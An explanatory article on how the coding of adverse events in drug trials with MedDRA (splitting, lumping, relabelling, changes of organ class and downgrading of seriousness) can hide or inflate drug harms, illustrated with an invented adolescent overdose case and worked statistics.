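# How the coding and classification of adverse events can hide drug harms

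## How does a patient's complaint become a number in a safety table?

Adverse event coding means replacing a trial doctor's description of a patient's complaint with a standard medical term. An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence in a trial participant, whether or not the drug caused it. A large trial produces thousands of them, and doctors at different hospitals word them differently. One writes "queasy", another "felt sick" and another "nausea". Nobody can count these together until someone decides that they are the same complaint. That person usually works for the sponsor, the company or body that runs and pays for the trial, and a company sponsor generally hopes to sell the drug.

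Much of this work is clerical, but it matters because of how drug trials look for harm. A sponsor designs a late-stage trial to find out whether the drug works, so it fixes the measure of benefit beforehand and plans the statistics around it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), guidance for companies that it still lists as final, that sponsors do not generally design these trials to test stated hypotheses about safety, and that the search for harms is often exploratory. A harm that nobody predicted shows up, if at all, as a line in a table with a bigger number in one column than in the other, and the choice of terms determines which lines the table has.

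The best-known dispute about such terms concerns antidepressants for children and adolescents. In 2004 the FDA had outside experts reclassify the possible suicidal events from the companies' trials. The experts found events the companies had missed and rejected many the companies had labelled too readily, which shows that bad coding can exaggerate a harm as well as hide one.

### What the doctor writes

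In this invented example, a fifteen-year-old girl is in a double-blind trial of an antidepressant against placebo, so neither she nor her trial doctor knows which she is getting. One evening, after a quarrel with her mother, she swallows twelve painkillers. An hour later she tells her mother, and the hospital admits her overnight. At her next trial visit she tells the doctor, "I'd had enough. I just wanted everything to stop."

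The girl could have said nothing, and might well have if she had slept it off at home. The doctor, whom regulators call the investigator, must now describe the evening in a few words. "Took 12 tablets after row with mother" would be accurate, and so would "overdose". "Suicide attempt" and "impulsive behaviour" are different interpretations of the same evening, though the first may be the right one. The doctor's wording, called the verbatim term, goes onto the case report form that the trial site fills in for each participant, and the coder will work from that wording.

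The form also has fields with fixed answers. Investigators do a little coding of their own here, as Sharma explains in *Introduction to MedDRA* (2021), a set of slides drawn from official training material: they enter the severity of an event as a number, 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and so on. The sponsor codes the free text later. In between comes data entry, when the sponsor's data managers look for gaps and contradictions and send questions back to the site. They have plenty to look for. Crepin, Villeneuve and Merle, whose 2014 conference poster Sharma cites, studied reports of serious adverse events to academic sponsors. In 15% of cases the wording of the event did not fit the rest of the report, in 9.3% nobody had given an opinion on cause, and in 3.6% it was unclear whether the event was serious. (Company trials may do better or worse; the poster covers only academic ones.)

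### Serious, severe and related

Besides a description of the event, the doctor records whether it was serious, how severe it was, and whether the treatment might have caused it. The definitions come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry agree on common rules. The FDA published them in the United States as *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), also known by its ICH number, E2A.

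"Severe" describes an event's intensity, and a severe headache may have little medical importance. "Serious" is a regulatory category based on outcome. An event is serious if the patient dies, is at risk of death at the time, needs admission to hospital or a longer stay there, suffers lasting or significant disability, or has a child with a birth defect. Medical judgement can add other important events, such as an allergic attack that needs intensive treatment in an emergency room. The girl's overdose was mild because she came to no physical harm, but it was also serious because the hospital admitted her. If the emergency doctor had sent her home at midnight, its classification as serious would have depended on someone's judgement. The possibility that thirty tablets could have killed her did not make the overdose life-threatening, because the definition covers only the risk that the patient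 actually faced.

Related to treatment means, roughly, that someone has a reasonable suspicion that the drug caused the event. There must be "facts (evidence) or arguments to suggest a causal relationship", in the FDA's text, which also admits that no standard international scale exists for the degrees of suspicion. The investigator gives an opinion and so does the sponsor. Under E2A a yes from either is enough, so a sponsor can add a suspicion but cannot cancel the doctor's. (Where American regulations differ from the guideline, the regulations prevail.)

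The girl's doctor sees a depressed teenager who took the tablets after a quarrel, and naturally answers "not related". That may be correct, but a doctor who judges one patient at a time cannot see whether overdoses after quarrels are more common among those who take the drug. Only a comparison of the groups can show that, which is why coders, as Sharma explains, must choose terms for every adverse event on the form, whatever anyone thinks caused it.

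The same three judgements affect who knows which treatment a patient received. The sponsor must report an event to regulators within 15 days if it is serious, suspected of a link to the drug, and unexpected, meaning that its nature or severity does not match the sponsor's existing product information. The limit is 7 days if such an event is fatal or life-threatening. The FDA recommends that the sponsor open the treatment code for the patient in the report, while the people who will analyse the results stay blind where possible. If the investigator opens the code first, the agency assumes that the sponsor knows the treatment too. So somebody at the sponsor may well know the treatment before anyone has finished coding the most serious suspected reactions, for which an unbiased choice of term matters most. The girl's event was judged "not related", so it needs no urgent report and her code stays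 closed.

### What the coder may do

The coder, who works for the sponsor or a firm it hires, makes the next decision. Software suggests a term when it finds a match for the doctor's words. The coder handles the rest and should also check the software's suggestions. Sharma gives the example of a program that coded "allergic to CAT scan" as an allergy to cats.

The terms come from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, and the official advice on choosing among them is *MedDRA Term Selection: Points to Consider*. An ICH working group brings out a new edition with each release of the dictionary, according to O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025), in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*, so the current edition is always the one that accompanies the current dictionary. Its main principles, in Sharma's summary, are these:

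- Choose the lowest-level term that most accurately reflects the doctor's words, and only a term that is still current.
- Choose terms for all the reported information, and add none.
- Where the doctor gives a diagnosis, code that rather than its symptoms: myocardial infarction, say, instead of chest pain, breathlessness and sweating.
- Treat death, disability and admission to hospital as outcomes, and code the event that led to them.

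The ban on adding information affects the girl's case most. Sharma writes that a coder may code only the reported words and may not interpret them or draw on other sources. If the hospital's discharge letter records that she wanted to die, but the form has only "took 12 tablets after row with mother", the coder cannot code a suicide attempt. The coder can ask the doctor for clarification, and the doctor can then change the wording or decline to. The rule is sensible because it stops a company's staff from rewriting what doctors report, but it also lets a vague phrase from a busy doctor pass through every later step unchanged.

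One word from the doctor can move the girl from one part of the safety table to another. An older version of the dictionary, reproduced in part in the *List of Preferred Terms included in the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Affairs*, had six terms under suicidal and self-injurious behaviour: completed suicide, suicidal attempt, suicidal behaviour, suicidal ideation, intentional self injury and self injurious behaviour. "Overdose" on its own belongs elsewhere in the dictionary, with injuries and poisonings, and *Points to Consider* covers overdose and self-harm under separate headings.

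Two sponsors can both follow the official advice and still code the same complaint differently. *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA* (Garmann, Samdal and colleagues, 2025) points out that *Points to Consider* offers a preferred approach and an alternative for some problems. An organisation should pick one, keep to it and write its conventions down.

The FDA's 2005 guidance is not legally binding, though a company that wants a drug approved has good reason to follow it. In it, the FDA asks sponsors to code every verbatim term to a standard preferred term, then to check the doctors' terms as well as the coders'. A doctor may write "acute liver failure" for a patient with only a raised liver enzyme, or use a vague phrase for a patient who left the trial because of a serious event. In such cases the sponsor may, in consultation with the agency, recharacterise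 the event to fit accepted definitions, but this should be the exception, and the sponsor should keep an audit trail of what changed.

The FDA wants sponsors to check whether coders have put serious events under milder terms. For example, facial oedema, which suggests an allergic reaction, might be coded as oedema, or suicidal ideation as "emotional lability". Sponsors should also check that different coders treat vague terms such as dizziness and vertigo consistently, and watch for related complaints being split across several terms or unrelated ones being grouped under one.

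In its passages on coding, the agency does not specify whether the coder should know which treatment a patient received. In a double-blind trial, coders normally don't know while the trial is running, because the treatment assignments are still concealed, but a coder who finishes or revises the work after the assignments are revealed can know. The agency leaves the timing to the sponsor, apart from advising that the coding be checked for consistency before the data are analysed.

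### The five levels of MedDRA

MedDRA arranges its terms in five levels, from the very specific to the very broad. Sharma traces an irregular heartbeat through all of them:

| Level | Term |
|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Dysrhythmias |
| Preferred term | Arrhythmia |
| High level term | Rate and rhythm disorders NEC (not elsewhere classified) |
| High level group term | Cardiac arrhythmias |
| System organ class | Cardiac disorders |

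The coder chooses only the lowest level term, and the levels above it follow automatically, according to the *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024), published by the Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO), which maintains the dictionary for the ICH. Each lowest level term belongs to exactly one preferred term. It may be a synonym, a different spelling or a more specific description, such as "bruising of face" under Contusion. A preferred term stands for a single medical concept, and safety tables usually count preferred terms. Qureshi (2016), in *The What and Why of MedDRA*, gives the numbers for version 19.0: 75,818 lowest level terms, 21,920 preferred terms, 1,732 high level terms, 335 high level group terms and 27 system organ classes. On average, three or four lowest level terms share one preferred term.

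Grouping reports under preferred terms removes some detail. For example, a bruise on the face appears in the table only as Contusion. MedDRA MSSO also keeps words such as "severe" and "mild" out of the dictionary unless they are part of a condition's name. "Severe headache" therefore becomes Headache, and its severity is recorded only in the number that the doctor entered separately.

A preferred term can belong to more than one system organ class. Influenza is both an infection and a disease of the airways, so it is listed under Infections and infestations and under Respiratory, thoracic and mediastinal disorders. If both classes counted it, a table of all 27 classes would show every case twice. Each preferred term therefore has one primary class, which for influenza is infections, and a full table shows it only there. A search of the respiratory class alone will still find it.

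The primary class is normally the one for the part of the body where the disease appears. MedDRA MSSO makes exceptions for infections, tumours and congenital conditions, which each have their own class, so that a reader can see all the tumours, for example, in one place. Terms in a few classes, including the one for test results, appear in no other class. A raised liver enzyme is listed under Investigations and not also among the liver disorders, so a reader who looks for liver damage only under Hepatobiliary disorders will miss it.

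The dictionary also changes. O'Hare and colleagues report that new versions come out on 1 March and 1 September, after medical officers review users' requests. The September version alters only the two lowest levels, while the March version can alter any of them. For version 25.1, MedDRA MSSO (2022) processed 1,083 requests and accepted 871. For version 29.0, released in March 2026, the newsletter RegIntelHub (2026) reports 1,380 requests processed and 1,042 accepted.

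Most of these changes are small, but they can shift a count when a lowest level term gets a new parent or a preferred term drops to the level below. For this reason, the FDA warns users of its drug label search tool that new versions may change the results. A development programme can run for years and outlast many versions. In its 2005 guidance, the agency advises using a single version throughout if possible, and in any case using the same version to analyse the events and write the proposed label.

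### COSTART, WHO-ART and the company dictionaries

MedDRA was first released in March 1999, so sponsors used other dictionaries for trials they analysed before then. In the United States they usually used COSTART (Coding Symbols for a Thesaurus of Adverse Reaction Terms), the FDA's own dictionary. Most European organisations used WHO-ART, the World Health Organization's Adverse Reaction Terminology, and the Japanese had a version called J-ART. Users usually combined these with the International Classification of Diseases, a general list of diagnoses. Many organisations altered the dictionaries to suit their needs, and those with enough money wrote their own. The drug company Hoechst, for instance, had the Hoechst Adverse Reaction Terminology System.

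MedDRA MSSO says the older dictionaries were replaced because they had too few specific terms for data entry and too few levels for searching, and they handled syndromes badly. There were also too many of them. A company might classify the events in its trials with one dictionary and patient reports after the launch with another, then convert everything for a foreign regulator that wanted a third. Each conversion took time and could lose or distort data. The ICH took up the problem in October 1994, started from the British medicines regulator's dictionary, and approved a usable version of MedDRA in July 1997.

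MedDRA adopted terms from older dictionaries but did not keep their arrangement. A term from COSTART may now fall under a different preferred term, so recoding the same events from the same trial can produce a different table. Garmann and colleagues count more than 78,000 current lowest level terms in version 26.1, and they observe that this level of detail makes searching more flexible but also makes inconsistent coding more likely.

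### From the term to the printed page

When the trial is over and the data are complete, the sponsor reveals which treatment each patient received, and its statisticians count the patients who had each event. In the usual table, each preferred term has a row under its primary system organ class, and each treatment group has a column. Each cell gives the number and percentage of patients who had the event at least once, so a patient with five headaches counts once under Headache. Suppose each group has 90 patients, the girl was taking the drug, and the coder chose a term for attempted suicide that applies to no other patient. The row for that term then shows 1 (1.1%) for the drug and 0 for placebo. If the coder had chosen "overdose" instead, the numbers would be the same but would appear further down the table, among the injuries.

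The table goes into the clinical study report, the full internal report of the trial that the sponsor prepares for regulators. For a serious event, the report should also contain a narrative, a short prose account of what happened to the participant. The sponsor's writers compile it from the records and may by then know which treatment the participant received. They decide whether to include the quarrel, the number of tablets and the girl's own words. A regulator can dispute the term in the table using details from the narrative that someone with only the table doesn't have.

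The journal article is written last. Its authors, often a mix of academic investigators and company staff, know which group took the drug and have room for perhaps one table of harms. They often print only the events that affected at least 5% of patients in any group. In a group of 90, that means at least five patients, so an event recorded only for the girl would be left out. Unless the authors mention her in a sentence on serious adverse events, readers will learn how many patients had headaches and nausea, but nothing about the twelve tablets.

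## How can the choice of terms make a harm look smaller?

Suppose the girl's overdose was one of many, and 4% of patients on the drug harmed themselves, against 1% on placebo. The safety table can still fail to show this difference, even if nobody conceals an event and every term is defensible. This can happen if the events are split among several terms, grouped with trivial events under one term, or listed in a part of the table where nobody looks for them.

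### Splitting

Splitting means spreading one kind of harm over several terms, so that each count is small. In an invented trial with 400 patients in each group, 16 patients on the drug and 4 on placebo harm themselves. The coders might put all 20 cases under a single term, or divide them evenly among four, say overdose, laceration, suicidal behaviour and intentional self injury.

| Coding | Drug | Placebo | p |
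|---|---|---|---|
| One term | 16 (4%) | 4 (1%) | 0.007 |
| Each of four terms | 4 (1%) | 1 (0.25%) | 0.18 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. Here it comes from a chi-square test without correction. For each cell of the table, the test takes the gap between the observed and the expected count, squares it and divides by the expected count, and then it adds up the results. If the drug had no effect, we would expect ten events in each group. Sixteen is six too many, and the sum comes to 7.4. In each of the four smaller rows we expect 2.5 events and see four. The gap is a quarter of what it was, so its square is a sixteenth, and the expected count is a quarter, which leaves a sum of about 1.8. In general, an even spread over *k* terms divides the statistic by roughly *k*. (The chi-square test is only approximate for counts this small.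 Fisher's exact test gives about 0.01 for the single row and 0.37 for each of the four, so the contrast does not depend on the choice of test.)

All 20 patients are still in the table, and the ratio in every row is still four to one. A reader who noticed four related rows with the same imbalance would be right to add them up. But the usual statistical methods treat each kind of adverse event as independent of the rest, as Vandenhende, Georgiou and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHIELD*. Small counts also give unstable ratios. If one of the four patients on the drug had been on placebo instead, four to one would have become three to two. A sensible reviewer therefore gives little weight to any of the four rows.

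A reporting threshold makes this worse because it removes the rows that a careful reader could have added up. The self-harm in the example affected 16 of the 400 patients on the drug (4%), so it would miss the 5% cut-off that many journal articles use, however it was coded. With a 2% cut-off, it would be reported if coded under a single term but omitted if split across the four smaller rows. A 5% cut-off can hide a more common harm in the same way. If 24 of the 400 patients have it (6%), an article would report it under one term but omit it if it were split across four terms with six patients (1.5%) each. A harm split evenly across four terms must affect 20% of patients before any row reaches 5%.

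*US FDA Looks To Standardize Premarketing Safety Assessments*, an article in the drug industry trade publication Pink Sheet, describes how reports of suicidal ideation might fall below the FDA's 2% threshold for a drug's label but pass it once reviewers add completed suicides, suicide attempts and suicidal depression. In the same article, Ellis Unger, then the director of one of the agency's drug evaluation offices, complained of "mind-numbing tables" that separate abdominal pain, upper abdominal pain and lower abdominal pain. Readers have to work out for themselves how many patients had a stomach ache, and adding up the rows would count a patient with both upper and lower pain twice.

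Some people call this practice "divide and hide". Unger did not think that companies were really trying to divide the signal. He said they fail to put it together because "it's not their job".

MedDRA divides symptoms so finely that coders can split one harm across several terms even when they work in good faith. Suppose one doctor writes "insomnia" and another writes "trouble falling asleep" for the same complaint. Coders would probably choose Insomnia for the first and Initial insomnia for the second, according to *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025). A table that lists these terms separately would then understate how many patients slept badly. The FDA gives the example of swelling. If pedal, generalised and peripheral oedema appear in separate rows, a reviewer may not see that the drug makes patients retain fluid.

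FDA reviewers have drawn up lists of terms that they count together, which show roughly how many terms the reports of a single harm can be split across. After removing entries that are not current preferred terms, *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) counts 17 terms for self-harm, 27 for insomnia, 58 for abdominal pain and 453 for haemorrhage. The lists include some loose matches, and no trial would use every term, but splitting the reports across only three or four terms can be enough to hide a harm.

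Syndromes are especially easy to split across several terms. Serotonin syndrome, a reaction to too much of the brain chemical serotonin, can involve agitation, tremor, sweating and fever. The coder enters one term if the doctor names the syndrome, but if the doctor lists only these four symptoms, the coder is not allowed to infer the diagnosis and must code each one separately. The patient's fever is then grouped with ordinary fevers in other people. The FDA mentions parkinsonism and drug withdrawal as other conditions that no single term describes well.

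In a trial of a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease, the signs of liver damage were scattered among several of the 72 preferred terms in its table, including Hepatic enzyme increased, Liver injury and Blood bilirubin increased. In *Knowledge-based Graphical Method for Safety Signal Detection in Clinical Trials*, Vandenhende, Georgiou and colleagues (2025) used software to group the terms by meaning. Every term in the liver group was more frequent than expected among the treated patients. The researchers work for the company that makes the software, and they chose a therapy whose effects on the liver were already known. The trial is therefore good evidence that the signs of a real harm can be scattered across terms, but weaker evidence that such software would find a harm nobody expected.

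### From WHO-ART to MedDRA

A finer dictionary makes it easier to split reports of one harm among several terms, and MedDRA is much finer than WHO-ART, the dictionary it replaced. In 2002, Brown examined how the change might affect signal detection, the search for early hints that a drug is causing a harm. He took 315 of WHO-ART's preferred terms, about a sixth of the total, and looked for the best matches in MedDRA. He found 943, about three for each old term. Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012) include his work in their systematic review, *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, and conclude that MedDRA carries a risk of "signal dilution".

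Brown's threefold figure counts the terms available, but coders do not use all of them. Two other studies in the review measured the increase in terms used for actual trial data. Fescharek and colleagues recoded one set from WHO-ART into MedDRA, which raised the number of different terms by 46%, from 214 to 312. Brown and colleagues had earlier coded a trial in both COSTART and MedDRA, using 169 terms in the first and 267 in the second, an increase of 58%. So the average dilution in practice was probably closer to one and a half times than three. But the average is a poor guide to any particular harm. Brown later found that the single word "pain" in a product label could correspond to 168 MedDRA terms.

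MedDRA's finer terms distort individual reports less than COSTART's do, although they scatter the reports across more terms. In the comparison of the two dictionaries, 90% of the MedDRA terms matched the doctors' words exactly or acceptably, against 62% for COSTART. The list of the ten most common adverse events in that trial changed substantially with the dictionary used, although the patients and their complaints were the same.

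Sponsors no longer choose between these dictionaries. WHO-ART has been obsolete since 2015, according to *WHO-ART legacy service* from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which developed and maintained the dictionary. But the problem that worried Brown has since grown. MedDRA had more than 18,000 preferred terms when Schroll and colleagues wrote their review, and more than 23,000 by the time Unger made his complaint.

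### Lumping

The opposite fault is lumping, which means using too few terms, so that a serious event is filed under a broad or mild term together with trivial ones. In the FDA's example, a few of the patients listed under "constipation" might have had toxic megacolon, a swelling of the bowel that can be fatal.

Suppose that 40 patients in each group of 400 have ordinary constipation, and that another six on the drug and none on placebo have toxic megacolon. Listed separately, the toxic megacolon cases give a p-value of about 0.014 by the same test, and most doctors would be alarmed by the counts alone. If those cases are coded as constipation, the constipation row shows 46 against 40, with a p-value of about 0.49. Unlike splitting, this raises the count, so the row easily passes a 5% frequency threshold and appears in the article, but it won't alarm readers.

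Lumping can happen at any stage. A coder may pick a vague term, as in a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine where suicidal events were coded as "emotional lability". Someone may also combine well-chosen terms afterwards to save space. Schroll and colleagues give the example of "gastrointestinal events", a heading that can cover both nausea and bleeding ulcers. Official coding advice can also lump different events together. At the time of their review, it recommended coding a chlamydial infection of the airways as "Chlamydial infection", which put it in the same row as the sexually transmitted kind.

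The doctor's severity ratings can help, but only if the table includes them. If the table shows only how many patients had each event, a headache that kept someone in bed for three days counts the same as one that passed within a few hours.

### Relabelling

Relabelling means recording an event as something other than a drug harm, such as a symptom of the illness or an accident. It often looks like good medicine, because doctors are trained to explain symptoms and can usually find an explanation in the patient's history.

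Proestel and colleagues describe a patient with a history of alcoholic pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas caused by drinking, who develops pancreatitis again during a trial. The doctor may well blame alcohol and write "alcoholic pancreatitis", which the coder enters unchanged. MedDRA's standard search for acute pancreatitis leaves out the alcoholic, autoimmune and obstructive forms on the presumption that drugs do not cause them. The doctor's guess about the cause therefore keeps the event out of the search a reviewer would use to look for a drug effect.

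Proestel and colleagues would count all such cases, for three reasons. The doctor may be wrong about the cause. A drug that harms the pancreas may first affect people whose pancreas alcohol has already damaged. And the drug may itself have produced the cause that the doctor names, as when a drug that produces gallstones leads to "obstructive pancreatitis". Counting every case will include some that really were due to alcohol, but randomisation should spread those about equally over the groups, so they make a difference harder to detect without favouring either side.

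A harm is even easier to attribute to the illness being treated. If a patient in an antidepressant trial becomes suicidal, the doctor can record it as worsening depression. Because the trial measures depression as its main outcome, the sponsor may treat the episode as the drug failing to work and not count it as a harm.

A harm can also drop out of the tables when it is coded with the same term as a problem the patient had before treatment. Tables normally show only treatment-emergent events, which are new or have become worse since treatment began. Nilsson and a colleague found at least 26 ways to apply this definition, according to Schroll and colleagues, and the same test data produced anywhere from two to seven adverse events. Much depends on how one decides that two complaints are the same. If a patient reports "headache" before treatment and "head pain" during it, the head pain is counted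 as new when the doctors' words are compared, but dropped as an old problem when preferred terms are compared. Comparing preferred terms is usually more sensible, but it also drops a real new event when two different illnesses share a preferred term.

Official coding rules have favoured milder terms for self-harm. According to Schroll and colleagues' summary, the 2011 edition of the official coding advice told coders to enter an intentional overdose as an overdose, not as a suicide attempt. They were to code "cut her own wrist" as a self-inflicted laceration unless the doctor's words made it clear that she meant to die. Few patients explain their intent clearly at such a time, and the form has room for only a few words. Schroll and colleagues point out that such rules, whatever their merits, make suicide attempts much harder to find.

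### Moving an event to another system organ class

The choice of term can also change where an event appears in the table. A sponsor cannot alter MedDRA's hierarchy, but the term it chooses determines the event's class. Proestel and colleagues mention three terms that a patient might think interchangeable. MedDRA classes "lethargy" as a nervous system disorder, "listless" as a psychiatric disorder, and "fatigue" as a general disorder. Reports of a drug that makes people tired can therefore be spread across three parts of the table without standing out in any of them. Reports of low blood sugar can be split in a similar way, because "hypoglycaemia" is classed with metabolism disorders and "blood glucose decreased" with test results.

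This matters most to people who read only part of a table. A psychiatrist who wants to know whether a drug makes patients suicidal will look under psychiatric disorders. If the coders entered all 16 cases of self-harm in the example as overdoses and lacerations, the cases are listed under injuries, and the psychiatrist may find no difference between the groups. If an article prints only the total for each class, readers cannot distinguish the 16 cases from accidental injuries such as twisted ankles.

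Reading the data one level up or down in MedDRA's hierarchy does not reliably solve the problem. *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* explains that each intermediate grouping collects terms from only one class, so it can miss a condition such as anaphylactic shock, which affects several organs at once. The groupings can also be too broad within a class. According to Proestel and colleagues, a reviewer who wanted every kind of abdominal pain would need at least two groupings, which would also include hiccups and bad breath.

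The fixed classes do not suit every trial either. Journot and colleagues, whose work Schroll and colleagues review, classified the events in an HIV trial according to the trial's aims, and they changed 23% of the primary classes. They had good reasons, but someone who wanted a different result could also give good reasons for changing the classes. An event's classification can also change without any decision by the sponsor. When Toneatti and colleagues updated from MedDRA version 5.0 to 6.1, 38 of 436 lowest level terms (9%) changed their preferred term, their class or both.

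### Downgrading seriousness or relatedness

An event can keep its proper term and still look much less important if it isn't classified as serious. For example, the hospital might keep the girl overnight in a short-stay ward, but the trial site might record this as an emergency department visit. If nobody ticks the box for hospital admission or judges the event serious on other grounds, the overdose would stay in the main table among hundreds of other events. It would not appear in the much shorter table of serious events, which reviewers read line by line. The sponsor would also have no duty to write a narrative about it, so a wrong term would be hard to catch.

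A doctor who thinks an event is unrelated to the drug may not record it at all, as Schroll and colleagues note. If the doctor records it as "not related", it still appears in the full table of adverse events, but it is left out when a sponsor or a journal article presents only the events that doctors considered related to treatment. In the earlier example, there were 16 cases of self-harm against four. If the doctors, without knowing which treatment each patient was taking, attributed half of the cases in each group to family quarrels and examinations, the table of related events would show eight against two, and the p-value would rise from 0.007 to about 0.056. A reader who uses the usual limit of 0.05 would conclude that the trial found no significant difference, even though the doctors judged both groups in the same way.

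### The algebra of misclassification

All these mechanisms produce two kinds of error: they leave patients who had the harm out of a row, or they put patients who did not have it in. Sensitivity, written Se, is the probability that a patient who had the harm counts under the term in question. Specificity, Sp, is the probability that a patient who did not have it stays out. If the true risk in a group is *p*, the risk that appears in the table is

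observed risk = Se·*p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)

The first part is the share of patients with the harm whom the coders catch. The second is the share of patients without it whom they count by mistake. Suppose the true risk is 4% on the drug (*p*₁) and 2% on placebo (*p*₀), so the drug doubles the risk.

| Errors | Drug | Placebo | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% | 2.0 | 2 points |
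| Half of the true events missed (Se 0.5, Sp 1) | 2% | 1% | 2.0 | 1 point |
| 2% of unaffected patients counted (Se 1, Sp 0.98) | 5.92% | 3.96% | 1.5 | 1.96 points |

Missed events don't change the ratio because they reduce the counts in both groups by the same proportion. They do reduce statistical power, the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. With 1,000 patients in each group, the true counts would be 40 against 20, with a p-value of about 0.009. If half the events in each group are missed, the counts fall to 20 against 10. The drug still appears to double the risk, but the p-value rises to about 0.066. Splitting is an error of this type, since each of the four rows has perfect specificity but includes only a quarter of the cases.

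False cases pull the ratio between the groups towards 1 but hardly change the difference. They come from patients without the harm, who make up 96% of the drug group and 98% of the placebo group, so they add nearly the same number to both. In groups of 1,000, about 19 false cases join the 40 true ones on the drug and about 20 join the 20 true ones on placebo, which lowers the ratio from 2 to about 1.5. The trial also loses some statistical power, as 59 cases against 40 gives a p-value of about 0.05. Lumping has this effect because it makes every patient with ordinary constipation a false case of toxic megacolon.

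False events dilute a drug's relative risk most when the harm is rare. If specificity stays at 0.98 and the true risks are 0.4% and 0.2%, the drug still doubles the risk, but the recorded risks are 2.39% and 2.20%, a ratio of about 1.09. Even a 2% false-positive rate can therefore hide nearly all of the relative increase. The most serious drug harms tend to be rare, so a coder who applies a serious term too broadly can hide a harm almost as well as one who avoids the term.

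The formula can also be rearranged to give the difference between the two groups:

observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1)(*p*₁ − *p*₀)

As long as the coding is better than random, the first bracket lies between 0 and 1. Errors that are equally common in both groups can therefore shrink the true difference but, on average, cannot enlarge or reverse it. Schroll and colleagues warn that uncertain coding leads to underestimating the link between a drug and a harm. In a small trial, however, a few mistakes can fall mostly in one group by chance and enlarge or reverse the difference.

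That protection disappears when the errors differ between the groups. If the true risks are again 4% on the drug and 2% on placebo, and coders miss half of the events on the drug but none on placebo, the table shows 2% in both groups and the drug appears to add no risk. If they instead miss half of the events on placebo but none on the drug, the table shows 4% against 1%, and the drug appears to quadruple the risk when it actually doubles it.

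Such a pattern can arise when the person who codes the events or revises the codes knows which treatment each patient received. Blinding removes that source of bias, but coding errors can still be more common in one group than the other. Suppose that a drug makes some patients agitated, so that they take overdoses on impulse and say nothing about wanting to die, while patients on placebo who attempt suicide more often leave a note. If a blinded coder records a suicide attempt only when the report's wording shows intent, the coder will miss more of the attempts on the drug, even though the same rule applies to everyone.

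### How the same choices can inflate a harm

Each of these choices can also make a drug look worse than it is. For example, a doctor might write "acute liver failure" when only a liver enzyme is raised. If a drug commonly raises that enzyme without doing lasting damage, this exaggeration will occur mostly in the treated group. If 2% of patients in each group truly have the harm, and doctors wrongly record it in 2% of the unaffected patients on the drug but in nobody on placebo, the table will show 3.96% against 2%. The drug will then appear to nearly double the risk of a harm it does not cause.

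A sponsor sometimes benefits when harms look larger. Schroll and colleagues observe that companies often market a new drug by claiming that it causes fewer harms than the old one. In a trial that compares the two, the sponsor gains if the old drug's adverse events get more serious-sounding terms.

Switching dictionaries can also raise an alarm. In another study covered by the review by Schroll and colleagues, White and colleagues coded about 200 reports on marketed drugs in both WHO-ART and MedDRA. In some cases the product label listed the WHO-ART term but not the MedDRA term. A known reaction could then be mistaken for an unexpected one and trigger an urgent report to regulators.

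Combining terms is the obvious remedy for splitting, but it can bring back the problem of lumping. The FDA suggests that breathlessness, cough, wheezing and pleuritis (inflammation of the lining of the lungs) might together give a more sensitive measure of lung damage than any one of them, but acknowledges that it would be less specific. The combined count would also include ordinary winter coughs. Analysts can also choose which terms to combine. Four terms can make 15 different groups, counting single terms, and ten can make 1,023. Somebody who tries enough of them after seeing the results can probably find one in which the drug looks dangerous and another in which it looks safe. The FDA therefore wants sponsors to define their groups beforehand where possible, though it accepts that some can be identified only once the data are in.

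Honest analysts can also disagree about how to group terms. Many companies and regulators now combine similar terms in product labels, but each does so in its own way, one product at a time. *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels*, a consensus document from an international working group, found no agreed conventions for which terms belong together.

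## How often do coders disagree, and how can error be told from deliberate bias?

Two honest coders can read the same words and choose different terms, and researchers have rarely measured how often this happens. For their 2012 review in *PLOS ONE*, Schroll and colleagues searched the medical databases PubMed, EMBASE and the Cochrane Library. They found 520 studies, of which 12 qualified. Only one of the 12 measured agreement between coders, and its two coders differed on 12% of the codes. Schroll and colleagues also report that independent physicians checked the codes and judged that 8% deviated from the original description.

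These two percentages measure different things. Two coders can choose different terms that are both acceptable, and they can also agree on a wrong one. It is also unclear what the 12% measures. Garmann and colleagues seem to be describing the same study when they write that two trained coders worked on events from HIV trials and that a committee then found 12% of the coding inaccurate, which would make the figure an error rate rather than a disagreement rate. In either case, it comes from two coders working on a single disease.

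### Ambiguous reports and ordinary ones

To find out why coders disagree, Garmann and colleagues recruited staff of Norwegian public health bodies who code reports of suspected side effects from drugs already on sale. These coders do not work for drug companies, so they have no product to protect. Of the country's 33 such coders, 26 took part, and each coded the same 11 passages from the national register. The researchers had picked most of the passages because they were ambiguous, and they agreed on a standard answer to each with the help of a MedDRA trainer. Of the 286 answers the coders gave, 103 (36%) matched the standard exactly.

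All 26 coders gave the standard answer to the easiest passage, which described itching without a rash. They also gave an easy rating to a passage about "water in the body", with swelling on the cheeks, around the eyes and in the hands, but no more than three of them chose the same set of terms for it. In the HIV study, the coders had made more of their mistakes on phrases they called difficult, but the Norwegian results suggest that a sponsor who double-checked only the hard cases would still miss some errors.

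An error rate depends partly on who sets the standard, and some of the answers counted as wrong were probably right. One report mentioned "low metabolism", for which the standard answer was Hypometabolism. None of the coders chose it, and 20 chose Hypothyroidism, because Norwegians call an underactive thyroid *lavt stoffskifte*, literally "low metabolism". Garmann and colleagues accept that the coders' choice was probably closer to what the report meant.

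Most of the substitutions were small. Of 152 substituted terms, 100 stayed within the same high level term, as when a coder entered Hypotension instead of Procedural hypotension, while 16 (11%) fell in a different system organ class. But even a small substitution can mislead a reader who has only the table, since pain in the upper abdomen and pain in the lower abdomen can come from different illnesses.

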